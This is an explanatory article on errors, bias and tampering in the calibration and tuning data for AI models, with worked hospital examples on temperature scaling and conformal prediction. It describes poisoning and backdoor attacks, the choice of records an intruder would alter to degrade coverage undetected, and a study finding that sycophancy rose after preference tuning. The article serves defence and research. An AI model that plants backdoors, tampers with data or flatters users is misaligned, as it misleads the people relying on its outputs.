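# Can calibration data be trusted? Errors, bias and tampering in the datasets used to tune AI models

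## What calibration data are and what trusting them involves

Calibration data are small datasets that engineers use to adjust an AI model after its main training. For example, a hospital that buys a program for reading chest X-rays may first test it on several hundred past cases, compare its answers with the recorded diagnoses, and correct the confidence levels it reports. If those cases contain mistaken diagnoses, an unusual mix of patients or deliberate changes to the file, the correction will reflect those problems. Developers use similar datasets to shrink language models, and larger ones to shape how those models respond to people. The trustworthiness of calibration data has to be judged separately from that of the original training data, because different people often assemble them later and for another purpose.

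### How a model is trained and then adjusted

A neural network produces an output by combining its input with a very large collection of numbers, called weights, according to a fixed recipe. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text, so the correct answers are already in the text.

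Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to get it used to long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but has had little practice at answering requests.

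Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The Olmo developers do it in three steps, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a response worth imitating. Preference tuning uses preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model learns to favour responses like the chosen one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and a fixed rule scores the attempts, for instance by checking a sum against an answer key. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining text. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which reuses two of the public Olmo sets, lists 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples and about 260,000 preference pairs.

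Other adjustments need cases that the model has never trained on. A network partly memorises its training examples, so it performs better on them than on new cases. An engineer who used them to check its confidence would overestimate its reliability. The EU's AI Act distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, and testing data to check it independently before sale. A set for correcting confidence comes closest to validation data, though the Act does not name it separately.

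### The four uses

The first kind of calibration concerns a model's confidence. A model that sorts X-rays attaches a probability to each answer, and its confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Penso (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, that this matters in medical imaging because images on which the model has low confidence go to a physician, so a confident mistake skips the human check. To correct overconfidence, engineers run the model on cases with known answers and fit an adjustment. In temperature scaling, a common method, the adjustment is a single number.

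Calibration data also set thresholds. In conformal prediction, the model returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The calibration cases are used to set the cut-off for including an answer, so that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate. According to *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting tampered training samples, about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes.

Calibration data for compression, by contrast, need no labels. Engineers make a language model smaller by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or removing the least important ones (pruning), and many methods run sample text through the model to find out which weights matter. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) followed existing common practice by using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in all. Some methods, such as simple rounding,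 use no data, but methods with calibration data typically preserve accuracy better, according to *Choosing your dataset* from the software project vLLM.

The fourth use is shaping behaviour, through fine-tuning examples and preference judgements. Even without an attacker, the effects can surprise the people who chose the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference tuning and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. Nearly half of the preference pairs came from a rule of thumb and nearly half from the judgements of another model, GPT-4.1. Training on the rule-made pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone.

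Strictly, "calibration data" means only the datasets used to adjust a model's confidence, set thresholds or guide compression. People also use the term for fine-tuning examples and preference judgements, which hides the fact that those datasets are usually much larger and are used to train the model further. "Tuning data" is a better name for the whole class.

### Three conditions of trust

Trust in any of these datasets depends on whether the records are accurate, whether they represent the cases the model will be used on, and whether anyone has altered them. The hospital's dataset can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

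Suppose a hospital draws 500 chest X-rays at random from last month's patients and locks the file away. The sample is representative and nobody has altered it. But a program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and sometimes misread "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia. Penso lists this kind of extraction as a source of wrong labels in medical imaging, along with images so ambiguous that physicians disagree about them. Penso also finds that wrong labels harm calibration more than they harm training.

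Now suppose that three specialists agree on every diagnosis and the file is again under lock, but all 500 patients were adults and the hospital installs the program in its children's clinic. Every record is true, but the correction may still be wrong for children. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to adjust a model and the data it receives in use. It can exist from the first day, as in the children's clinic, or develop later, even if the dataset's records never change. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, gives the example of an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres.

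In the last case, an intruder adds a faint mark to the corner of some scans of healthy lungs, and the hospital fine-tunes the program on them. The diagnoses are still correct, and the mix of ages, wards and scanners still matches the clinic's, but the program may nevertheless learn to treat the mark as a sign of health. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls an attack "clean label" when a human checker would judge the label on every altered record to be correct. Strictly speaking, the marked scans are not representative, but no ordinary comparison of patients would reveal that.

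Accuracy and representativeness depend on what the records contain and where the model will be used, while integrity depends on the file's history, which its contents may not show. They therefore need different remedies. For example, a digital signature can establish that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but it cannot detect or correct a diagnosis that was already wrong.

EU law similarly separates data quality from tampering. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The European Commission's *Article 15*, on cybersecurity, covers tampering. The cybersecurity duties are not yet in force. They start on 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk system and 2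 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

### Why small datasets deserve attention

Olmo 3's pretraining text is more than 20 million times the size of the usual compression sample, so each record in the sample has far more influence than one in the pretraining text.

In a hypothetical example, the program reports about 90% confidence on 40 of the hospital's 500 cases and is right on 36, so its confidence is accurate. If the recorded diagnosis is wrong for four of those 36, the program appears right on only 32 of 40, or 80%, and the engineer lowers its confidence unnecessarily. Four bad records move the measured accuracy by ten percentage points. In a set a hundred times as large, with the same proportions, they would move it by a tenth of a point. The engineer's correction also applies to every later patient, including those who look nothing like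 the four.

A small calibration set is not always harmful. The detector in *RPP* worked almost as well with 100 calibration cases as with 1,000, because tampered and ordinary samples scored so differently that the exact cut-off hardly mattered. People can also reread a small set to check it, as two radiologists could with 500 X-rays, but not a set of 5.9 trillion tokens.

People may never look at the calibration data they use. For compression, vLLM recommends data that resemble the intended use, but it also suggests starting with a standard public dataset, which the user loads by typing its name. According to NVIDIA's *Changelog* (2026), one of the main scripts in the company's compression tool uses a default mixture of news articles and NVIDIA's own tuning data if the user names no dataset. Such defaults can suit the task badly. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026),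 models calibrated on C4, a standard collection of web text, lost much of their ability to write code once pruning had removed 60% of the weights.

The same changelog records that NVIDIA dropped two parts of another dataset that its tool offers by name, one because its records did not share a consistent structure and the other because of a single malformed row. Both faults were discovered because they made the loading software fail, but a correctly formatted row with nonsensical contents would have loaded without an error.

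### Who can alter the data

Between the first recording of a fact and its use in an adjustment, data pass through several hands.

| Who | What they could change | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The content, before anyone collects it | A clinic submits false or edited scans |
| Collector | Which records enter and which stay out | A clerk leaves out the program's worst mistakes |
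| Labeller | The answers or preferences attached to records | A contractor marks difficult scans as healthy |
| Host | The copy that others download | A website serves an altered file |
| Tool maker | How software selects, converts or loads records | An update silently skips one scanner's images |
| Insider | Any of these, after the data arrive | An employee edits the stored diagnoses |

Several of these are more than hypothetical. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that aims to corrupt data at the source by supplying website owners with faulty computer code to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. It was unclear how many owners had joined or whether the companies could filter the code out. The NSA and its partners describe a cheaper method that exploits public datasets distributed as lists of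 web addresses. Whoever buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. For many such datasets, about $1,000 would buy enough addresses for an effective attack, and in one case $60 would. They also warn that attackers could make false edits to Wikipedia just before its scheduled snapshots, and cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia is vulnerable to this.

These figures describe huge collections and apply only partly to calibration sets. C4, for example, is a fixed copy of web pages from 2019, so buying an expired web address today doesn't change it. The concern is that whoever hosts the copy could alter it.

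Calibration data sometimes come from partners. For example, hospitals that cannot share patient records may each compute scores locally and send only the scores to a central server, which uses them to set a common threshold. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines what dishonest participants can do in such a scheme. Reporting scores that are too low makes the prediction intervals too narrow, so they miss the true value too often, while reporting scores that are too high makes the intervals so wide that they are of little use. The server never sees the patient records, so it cannot check the scores against them.

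Deletion leaves no false record to find. If a collector omits the cases in which the program was confident and wrong, every line in the file is still true. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers studying poisoning have concentrated on inserting or substituting content and have largely neglected removal.

### Altering the data, the model, the software or the input

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data to change the model trained or adjusted on them. In the textbook version, the attacker adds a trigger, such as an unusual word, to some records and changes the answers attached to them. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears, when it gives the attacker's answer. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and researchers measure it by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Poisoning can also work without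 a trigger. For example, false scores that shift a threshold affect everyone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a general weakening of a model's safety behaviour after fine-tuning as a separate category from backdoors.

An attacker can also change the model without touching the data. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: adding records to the fine-tuning data, editing the weights directly, publishing a tainted adapter (a small file of extra weights that others download and attach), and uploading data through a company's fine-tuning service. Even a perfect audit of the victim's dataset would miss tainted adapters and direct edits to the weights, because neither changes that dataset.

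A software bug can do comparable damage without an attacker. NVIDIA's changelog describes a bug in which its tool failed to load some of a model's weights correctly. After pruning, the model scored no better than chance on a standard multiple-choice test. Anyone who saw only the score might well have blamed the calibration text.

Finally, someone can manipulate the input while the model is in use, which changes the answer but not the model. News reports often call this poisoning too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries generally draw on pages fetched when a user asks a question, so the false posts probably affected the answer as input rather than as training data.

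Attacks are hard to tell from innocent changes in practice. The NSA and its partners offer the rule of thumb that gradual changes in a system's performance suggest distribution shift and abrupt ones suggest an attacker. But innocent changes can also be abrupt, as in their own example of a change of units between miles and kilometres, and an attacker could make changes gradually.

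## Data that adjust a model's stated confidence

Most engineers who correct an overconfident model use temperature scaling. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed it for image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The hospital would use the 500 past X-rays to set the method's single number, which would then change the confidence attached to every later diagnosis.

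### Temperature scaling step by step

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, known as a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The answer with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Temperature scaling adds one step before softmax, dividing every score by the same positive number, the temperature *T*:

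$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of answer *k* and $p_k$ its adjusted probability. A temperature above 1 draws the scores together and lowers the confidence, while one below 1 spreads them apart and raises it. Division by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so the model gives the same answers as before. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property. (Chatbots often have a temperature setting too. The formula is the same, but there a person picks *T* by hand to make the text more or less random.)

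To choose *T*, the engineer runs the model on the calibration set and notes the probability it gives to each recorded answer. A computer then searches for the *T* that minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities. This average is small when the recorded answers receive high probabilities and grows quickly when one receives a probability near zero. The calculation does not test whether the recorded answers are true.

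Suppose a model sorts scans into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and always reports 90% confidence. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, which equals the log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. On 1,000 calibration cases, the model is right 800 times. The negative log-likelihood is then smallest when the model reports 80%, for which the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Dividing the scores by *T* = 2.197/1.386 = 1.585 therefore lowers the reported confidence to 80%.

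### What altered labels do

Now suppose that someone changes the labels of 150 of the 200 cases the model got wrong, so that they match its answers. The model then appears to be right on 950 cases. The best-fitting confidence is 95%, with log-odds of 2.944, which makes *T* = 0.746. The model now reports 95% on every scan, but its true accuracy is still 80%. Calibration has increased the overstatement of its accuracy from ten percentage points to fifteen.

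An accuracy test would not reveal this fault, because the model gives the same answers at either temperature and scores 80% on correctly labelled scans both times. The engineer could detect it from the negative log-likelihood on those scans, which would be 0.640 instead of 0.500, but only with a second set of labels that the intruder did not reach, because the calibration looks perfect on the altered file.

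A fitted temperature below 1 might arouse suspicion. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) notes that fitted values are usually above 1 because most networks start out overconfident. But an intruder could keep the temperature above 1 by changing fewer labels. Changing 80 instead of 150 gives *T* = 1.10 and a reported confidence of 88%, which looks like an ordinary mild correction.

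A temperature below 1 can also have an innocent cause. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the negative log-likelihood keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, where the model would report 100% confidence in every prediction. They think the most likely reason is that the calibration set is too small, and suggest forbidding temperatures below 1. In the example, that rule would keep the reported confidence at 90%, which limits the damage but does not correct the original error.

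### Measuring miscalibration

The usual summary of how far confidence strays from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort *n* test cases into *M* bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

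In the example, all cases fall into the same bin. Measured against the true labels, the ECE is 10 percentage points before calibration, zero after calibration on unaltered data, and 15 points after calibration on altered data.

ECE has well-known defects. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can have an ECE of zero if it ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of each class, although its confidence is then useless for telling one case from another. The result also depends on the bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence inside the same bin cancel out, and because an accurate model puts most cases in the top bins, the other bins have little effect on the score. Adaptive ECE, a common variant, puts equal numbers of cases in each bin. Neither version reveals errors in the calibration labels if the test labels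 contain the same errors.

### Why flexible methods follow bad data more closely

Temperature scaling can only raise or lower confidence everywhere at once, but Platt scaling, a method for two classes, can also correct a model's bias towards one class. It multiplies the raw score by one fitted number and adds another; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which nothing is added. If a careless labeller marks many healthy scans as pneumonia, the added number will shift every later patient's score towards pneumonia and may reverse some borderline diagnoses.

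Isotonic regression maps the model's original probability to a corrected one using a step function that never decreases, rather than a fixed formula. The height of each step is the share of positive labels among the calibration cases in it. If a step contains only 20 cases, one wrong label changes its height by five percentage points, provided the step's edges don't move. Temperature scaling would use the same label along with 999 others to fit a single number.

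Matrix scaling recombines the scores of all the classes. For a dataset of 200 bird species, Guo and colleagues had to fit its 40,200 parameters on 2,897 images. Matrix scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.19% to 21.13%, while temperature scaling cut it to 1.85%. Nobody had tampered with the labels, but matrix scaling fitted chance patterns in the small sample, and it would fit labelling errors just as readily.

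### Experiments with wrong labels

The most direct evidence comes from Penso's thesis. Penso took networks trained on correctly labelled medical images and calibrated them on cases where each label had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random wrong one. The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, on correctly labelled test images for ResNet-50, one of the three network designs.

| Images | No calibration | Temperature scaling, correct labels | Temperature scaling, 20% wrong | Matrix scaling, 20% wrong |
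|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.51 | 1.35 | 11.84 | 12.21 |
| Skin lesions | 1.69 | 0.61 | 16.50 | 17.50 |
| Colon tissue | 11.50 | 2.30 | 12.90 | 27.14 |

Temperature scaling on the wrong labels made the model's calibration worse in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. Matrix scaling did about as badly on two of the datasets and far worse on the third.

Random label errors lower the model's stated confidence, whereas the intruder's changes raise it. Random errors mostly turn correct answers into apparent mistakes, so the model looks less accurate than it is. In the two-class example, flipping 20% of the labels at random would leave about 680 apparent successes out of 1,000 and a reported confidence of 68%. This mistake is safer for the hospital because it sends more scans to physicians, but it wastes their time.

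Calibrating on bad labels can still be better than not calibrating if the model is already very overconfident. In a second experiment, Penso put errors in the training labels as well as the calibration labels. On a version of the chest X-rays with the healthy cases removed, the network's adaptive ECE was 21.3 points, and temperature scaling on labels that were 20% wrong lowered it to 10.5. On the skin lesions, where the network started at 4.8, the same procedure raised it to 19.1.

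If the errors are random and their rate is known, a formula can correct for them. Penso's method estimates the true accuracy in each bin from the apparent accuracy. In the example, (0.68 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) gives the true 80%. With the rate known, the method brought the ECE for the three rows of the table to between 1.3 and 2.5 points. If someone deliberately changed 15% of the labels, and the engineer knew the rate but assumed the changes were random, the formula would turn the apparent 95% into more than 100%. The method caps the estimate at 100%, so the correction would make the model even more overconfident.

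Even an accurate label can mislead if it hides disagreement among annotators, and datasets usually keep only the majority's choice. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on single labels with temperatures fitted on the full spread of opinion, using about 51 judgements per image and 100 per pair of sentences. Single labels gave too low a temperature in all nine settings, and so too much confidence. The effect was slight for photographs of everyday objects and much larger for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the ideal temperature was roughly two to three and a half times the one fitted on single labels. Isotonic regression did no better on the sentence pairs and often did worse. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the assumption that each case has one true label, rather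 than to inflexible methods.

Dogah's language models had at most 340 million weights, far fewer than current chatbots, and on half of the sentence data they chose the right one of three answers only about half the time. Larger language models do need calibration. According to Mattei and Loureiro, they are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make them less so, and developers have used labelled calibration data to correct this. Researchers have largely not measured how much wrong labels would interfere with that correction. *SupportCal* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate such models without labels, which would remove the risk from wrong labels.

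There is even less evidence on sabotage. Penso's errors are random, and the intruder example above is a calculation, not an experiment. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes the closest case, a 2023 attack by Zeng and colleagues that poisoned a model's training data to make it highly confident about chosen inputs unlike anything the model was meant to handle. The attack did not alter the calibration set.

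### When the cases change

Calibration can fail under distribution shift even when the labels are correct. A temperature fitted on sharp images reflects how often the model is right on sharp images. If blur reduces the model's accuracy more than its confidence, the old temperature leaves it overconfident on blurred images.

Ovadia and colleagues tested this on two standard image collections, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling was still better than no calibration, but averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better under strong distortion. Joy and colleagues found the same pattern. For one network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 2.15% to 0.93% on clean images, but only from 15.70% to 12.19%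 on corrupted ones, where accuracy had dropped from 96% to 75%.

Newer methods have reduced the problem. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, fitted several on clean images from 100 classes and applied them unchanged to corrupted versions, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Their own method, QaTS, gives each case its own temperature, according to how its confidence ranks among the calibration cases. These are the ECEs, in percent, for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network than the earlier two studies used:

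| Test images | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.79 | 9.43 | 4.67 | 2.26 |
| Severity 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 13.78 | 3.35 |
| Severity 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 15.63 | 5.42 |
| Severity 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 20.55 | 9.89 |

Isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout, so the simplest method is not always the safest. A single temperature was too crude here to correct the model even on clean images. But extra flexibility did not improve QaTS, which has only two numbers to fit. A version with ten adjustable segments did equally well on clean images (2.25%) and worse at the highest severity (10.64%). Even the best method's error more than quadrupled between the clean images and the worst ones.

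No choice of temperature can separate right answers from wrong ones if both come with the same confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about degraded images, reports a negative result for temperature scaling and gives this explanation.

### Attacks on the input

An attacker can also distort confidence when the calibration data and the temperature are sound. Obadinma and colleagues made small changes to the images a model received during use, designed to keep its answers the same but lower its confidence in the right ones and raise it in the wrong ones. On one image classifier, the ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.606 while accuracy stayed at 88%, so an accuracy test would not detect this attack, just as it would not detect the altered labels. The attack affects only the altered images, whereas a bad temperature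 affects every case until someone refits it on trustworthy labels. Refitting does not correct the model's confidence on altered images.

Researchers and news reports sometimes call such attacks poisoning. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports "poisoned" ECEs of 6.9% to 52.8% for models that choose actions without reasoning first, when their inputs contained injected text. Unlike the image attack, the injected text also changed the models' choices. The models made some of the wrong choices with high confidence, so accepting only the most confident decisions did not reliably remove them.

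## Data that set thresholds in conformal prediction

Unlike temperature scaling, conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee. If an engineer asks for sets of answers that contain the true one 90% of the time, the sets will contain it at least that often, however poor the model is. Because the guarantee depends on the calibration cases and not on the model, the engineer can calculate how much damage a given number of bad records can do.

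### Setting the threshold

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the engineer trains the model on one part of the labelled data and keeps another part for calibration. A nonconformity score measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer. If the hospital's program gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 22% of fluid on the lungs and 8% of a healthy chest, the scores are 0.30, 0.78 and 0.92.

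Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, set out the procedure. The engineer computes the score of the recorded answer for each of the *n* calibration cases and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank *k*:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \hat{q} = S_{(k)}$$

Here α is the share of misses the engineer will tolerate, the brackets mean rounding up, and $S_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th smallest score. For a new case *x*, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold:

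$$C(x) = \{\,y : S(x,y) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With a threshold of 0.85, the set for the patient above would contain pneumonia and fluid on the lungs. When the answer is a number, such as a patient's age, the score is usually the distance between the predicted and true values, and the set is an interval around the prediction.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. The rank is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, rounded up to 901, and the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The guarantee is

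$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof needs exchangeability, the assumption that someone could shuffle the calibration cases and the new case together without changing their joint distribution. The score of the new patient's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true answer if that score takes one of the first 901 places, which has a probability of 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

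This is an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Coverage can be lower for a particular group of patients. It also varies by chance from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point for sets of 1,000 cases and three for sets of 100.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set thresholds on clean photographs and applied them to corrupted ones. The prediction sets contained the true answer for 84% of moderately brightened images and 50% of moderately blurred ones. Under the strongest change in contrast, 5% of the sets contained the true answer, and 76% were empty because no answer scored below the threshold. Engineers can count empty sets without knowing any true answers, so they can get some warning of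 this kind of failure.

For language models, the surrounding conversation alone can break the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated four models on answers they gave without outside pressure, then tested them after they had seen answers from peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. The shortfall was 8.6 points with a 95% target. It disappeared with a 99% target, but only because the prediction sets were so large that they carried almost no information.

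An attacker who alters the inputs during use also breaks exchangeability. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) alter the calibration images in the same way before setting the threshold. If both alterations have the same strength, the two groups of images are comparable again. Because the engineer rarely knows the attack's strength, Qian and Xing aim to keep coverage within a band, such as 87% to 93% when the target is 90%. Stronger alterations during calibration enlarge the prediction sets and keep coverage in the band against stronger attacks, but they do not widen the range of attack strengths that the method can handle.

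### Fifty altered records

Now suppose the new patients do resemble the old ones, but an intruder can alter 50 of the hospital's 1,000 calibration records. The intruder can give a record a very low score by changing its diagnosis to the one the program is confident about. The effect depends on which 50 records the intruder chooses.

| Change to the file | Rank used | Place of the threshold among the original 1,000 scores | Coverage |
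|---|---|---|---|
| None | 901 of 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% |
| Delete 50 records at random | 856 of 950 | about 901st | 90.0% |
| Add 50 very low scores | 946 of 1,050 | 896th | 89.5% |
| Replace 50 random records with very low scores | 901 of 1,000 | about 896th | 89.5% |
| Delete the 50 highest scores | 856 of 950 | 856th | 85.5% |
| Replace the 50 highest scores with very low ones | 901 of 1,000 | 851st | 85.0% |

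The last attack raises the number of misses from 100 to 150 per thousand patients. Removing the highest scores would cause nine-tenths of that increase on its own, because those scores belong to the cases the program handled worst, which are the reason the sets need to be so large. Adding 50 false records does less harm because it puts 50 low scores at the bottom of the ranking but leaves the difficult cases in place.

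An intruder can also push the threshold up. If any 100 of the records receive extremely high scores, only 900 genuine scores remain, so the 901st score, which sets the threshold, is false. Every set then contains every answer. With 99 false records, the threshold would still be a genuine score, though possibly the highest genuine score in the file. The hospital's staff would notice sets that list every diagnosis on the first day. A fall in coverage from 90% to 85% would be harder to notice, because measuring it takes reliable diagnoses for many new patients.

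### Random contamination

Statisticians often study a milder kind of damage, in which each record independently has a probability δ of coming from some other source. The source can be anything, including one designed to do harm, but nobody picks which records it replaces. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the miss rate is then at most α/(1−δ). For 5% contamination and a 90% target, the worst-case coverage is

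$$1-\frac{\alpha}{1-\delta} = 1-\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 89.5\%$$

This differs from the 85% above because different genuine records survive. In both cases, the 50 false scores rank lowest, so the threshold is the 851st smallest of the 950 remaining genuine scores. If the 50 lost records were random, those 950 still represent the original patients, and the threshold lies 89.5% of the way up. If the lost records were the 50 highest, it lies only 85% of the way up the original thousand.

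A stricter coverage target widens the gap between the effects of random contamination and of replacing the highest scores. With a 99% target, random contamination of 5% can reduce coverage to 98.9%, while replacing the 50 highest scores reduces it to 94%, which means six times as many misses as the target allows.

Whether the number of replaced records is fixed or left to chance makes little difference. In *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) found the same contamination terms in their bounds for both cases when the records were picked at random. The worst-case change in the length of prediction intervals is finite if the contaminated share, δ, is below the target error rate, α, but the intervals can become arbitrarily long once δ reaches α. The change also depends on how many genuine scores lie near the threshold, because where scores are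 sparse, moving the threshold a few places up the ranking raises it sharply. In a simulation with 5,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the intervals grew much faster as contamination approached 10%. On real data with more ordinary kinds of contamination, such as shifted values or noisier measurements, the change usually stayed below the worst case.

An engineer who knows an upper limit on δ can compensate by replacing α with α(1−δ). In the example, this means taking the 906th score instead of the 901st. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for large calibration sets, no smaller correction works in every case.

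The 906th score is not a high enough threshold if someone deliberately replaces scores. To keep 90% coverage after losing the 50 highest scores, the hospital would have to use the 951st, which is in effect a 95% target. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) computes conservative thresholds of this sort for attackers who can make limited changes to calibration images or labels. A higher threshold enlarges the sets even if nobody attacks. In the example, it also makes it easier for an intruder to make the sets useless, because 50 extremely high scores are now enough to put every answer in every set, instead of 100.

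### When label errors only enlarge the sets

Ordinary labelling mistakes usually raise the threshold. A reasonably good model gives a wrong label a low probability, so a mislabelled case gets a high score. The prediction sets become larger than necessary and contain the true answer more often than guaranteed.

Clarkson and colleagues make this precise. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the shares of clean and contaminating scores that fall below a given value, coverage of clean new cases is at least

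$$(1-\alpha) - \delta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F_2(\tilde{q}) - F_1(\tilde{q})\bigr]$$

where $\tilde{q}$ is the threshold from the contaminated data. If contaminating scores tend to be higher than clean ones, fewer of them fall below the threshold, the bracket is negative and the guarantee survives. This is true however much contamination there is. If they tend to be lower, coverage can fall. Clarkson and colleagues tested this with simulated measurements, some of which had a different amount of random error from the rest. Coverage rose above the target when the contaminating errors were larger than the normal ones and fell below it when they were smaller.

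In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues concluded from examples and experiments that engineers can usually ignore label errors, unless someone designed them to do harm. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) is more cautious. Its analysis makes no assumptions about how label errors arise, and shows that they can raise or lower coverage.

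Unintentional errors can lower coverage. Suppose a tired radiologist accepts the model's suggestion whenever a scan is hard to read. On the scans where the model is wrong, the recorded diagnosis now agrees with it, so a high score becomes a low one. The intruder made the same change deliberately. Einbinder and colleagues' conclusion is therefore safest when the labellers work without seeing the model's answers.

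Errors that keep the guarantee intact can still make the sets too large to be useful. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses, and in 20% of cases the records list a random one instead of the true diagnosis. An engineer requires the sets to contain 90% of the recorded diagnoses. Sets that always contained the true diagnosis would match only the 80% of labels that nobody replaced. To reach 90%, they would also have to contain half of the random labels, which takes an average of at least five diagnoses per set.

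### Corrections that need the error rate

If the engineer knows how often random labels replace true ones, there is a way round this. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method that Penso and others developed. With *K* possible answers and a replacement rate β, the share of recorded labels that the sets contain is

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{true coverage} \;+\; \beta\times\frac{\text{average set size}}{K}$$

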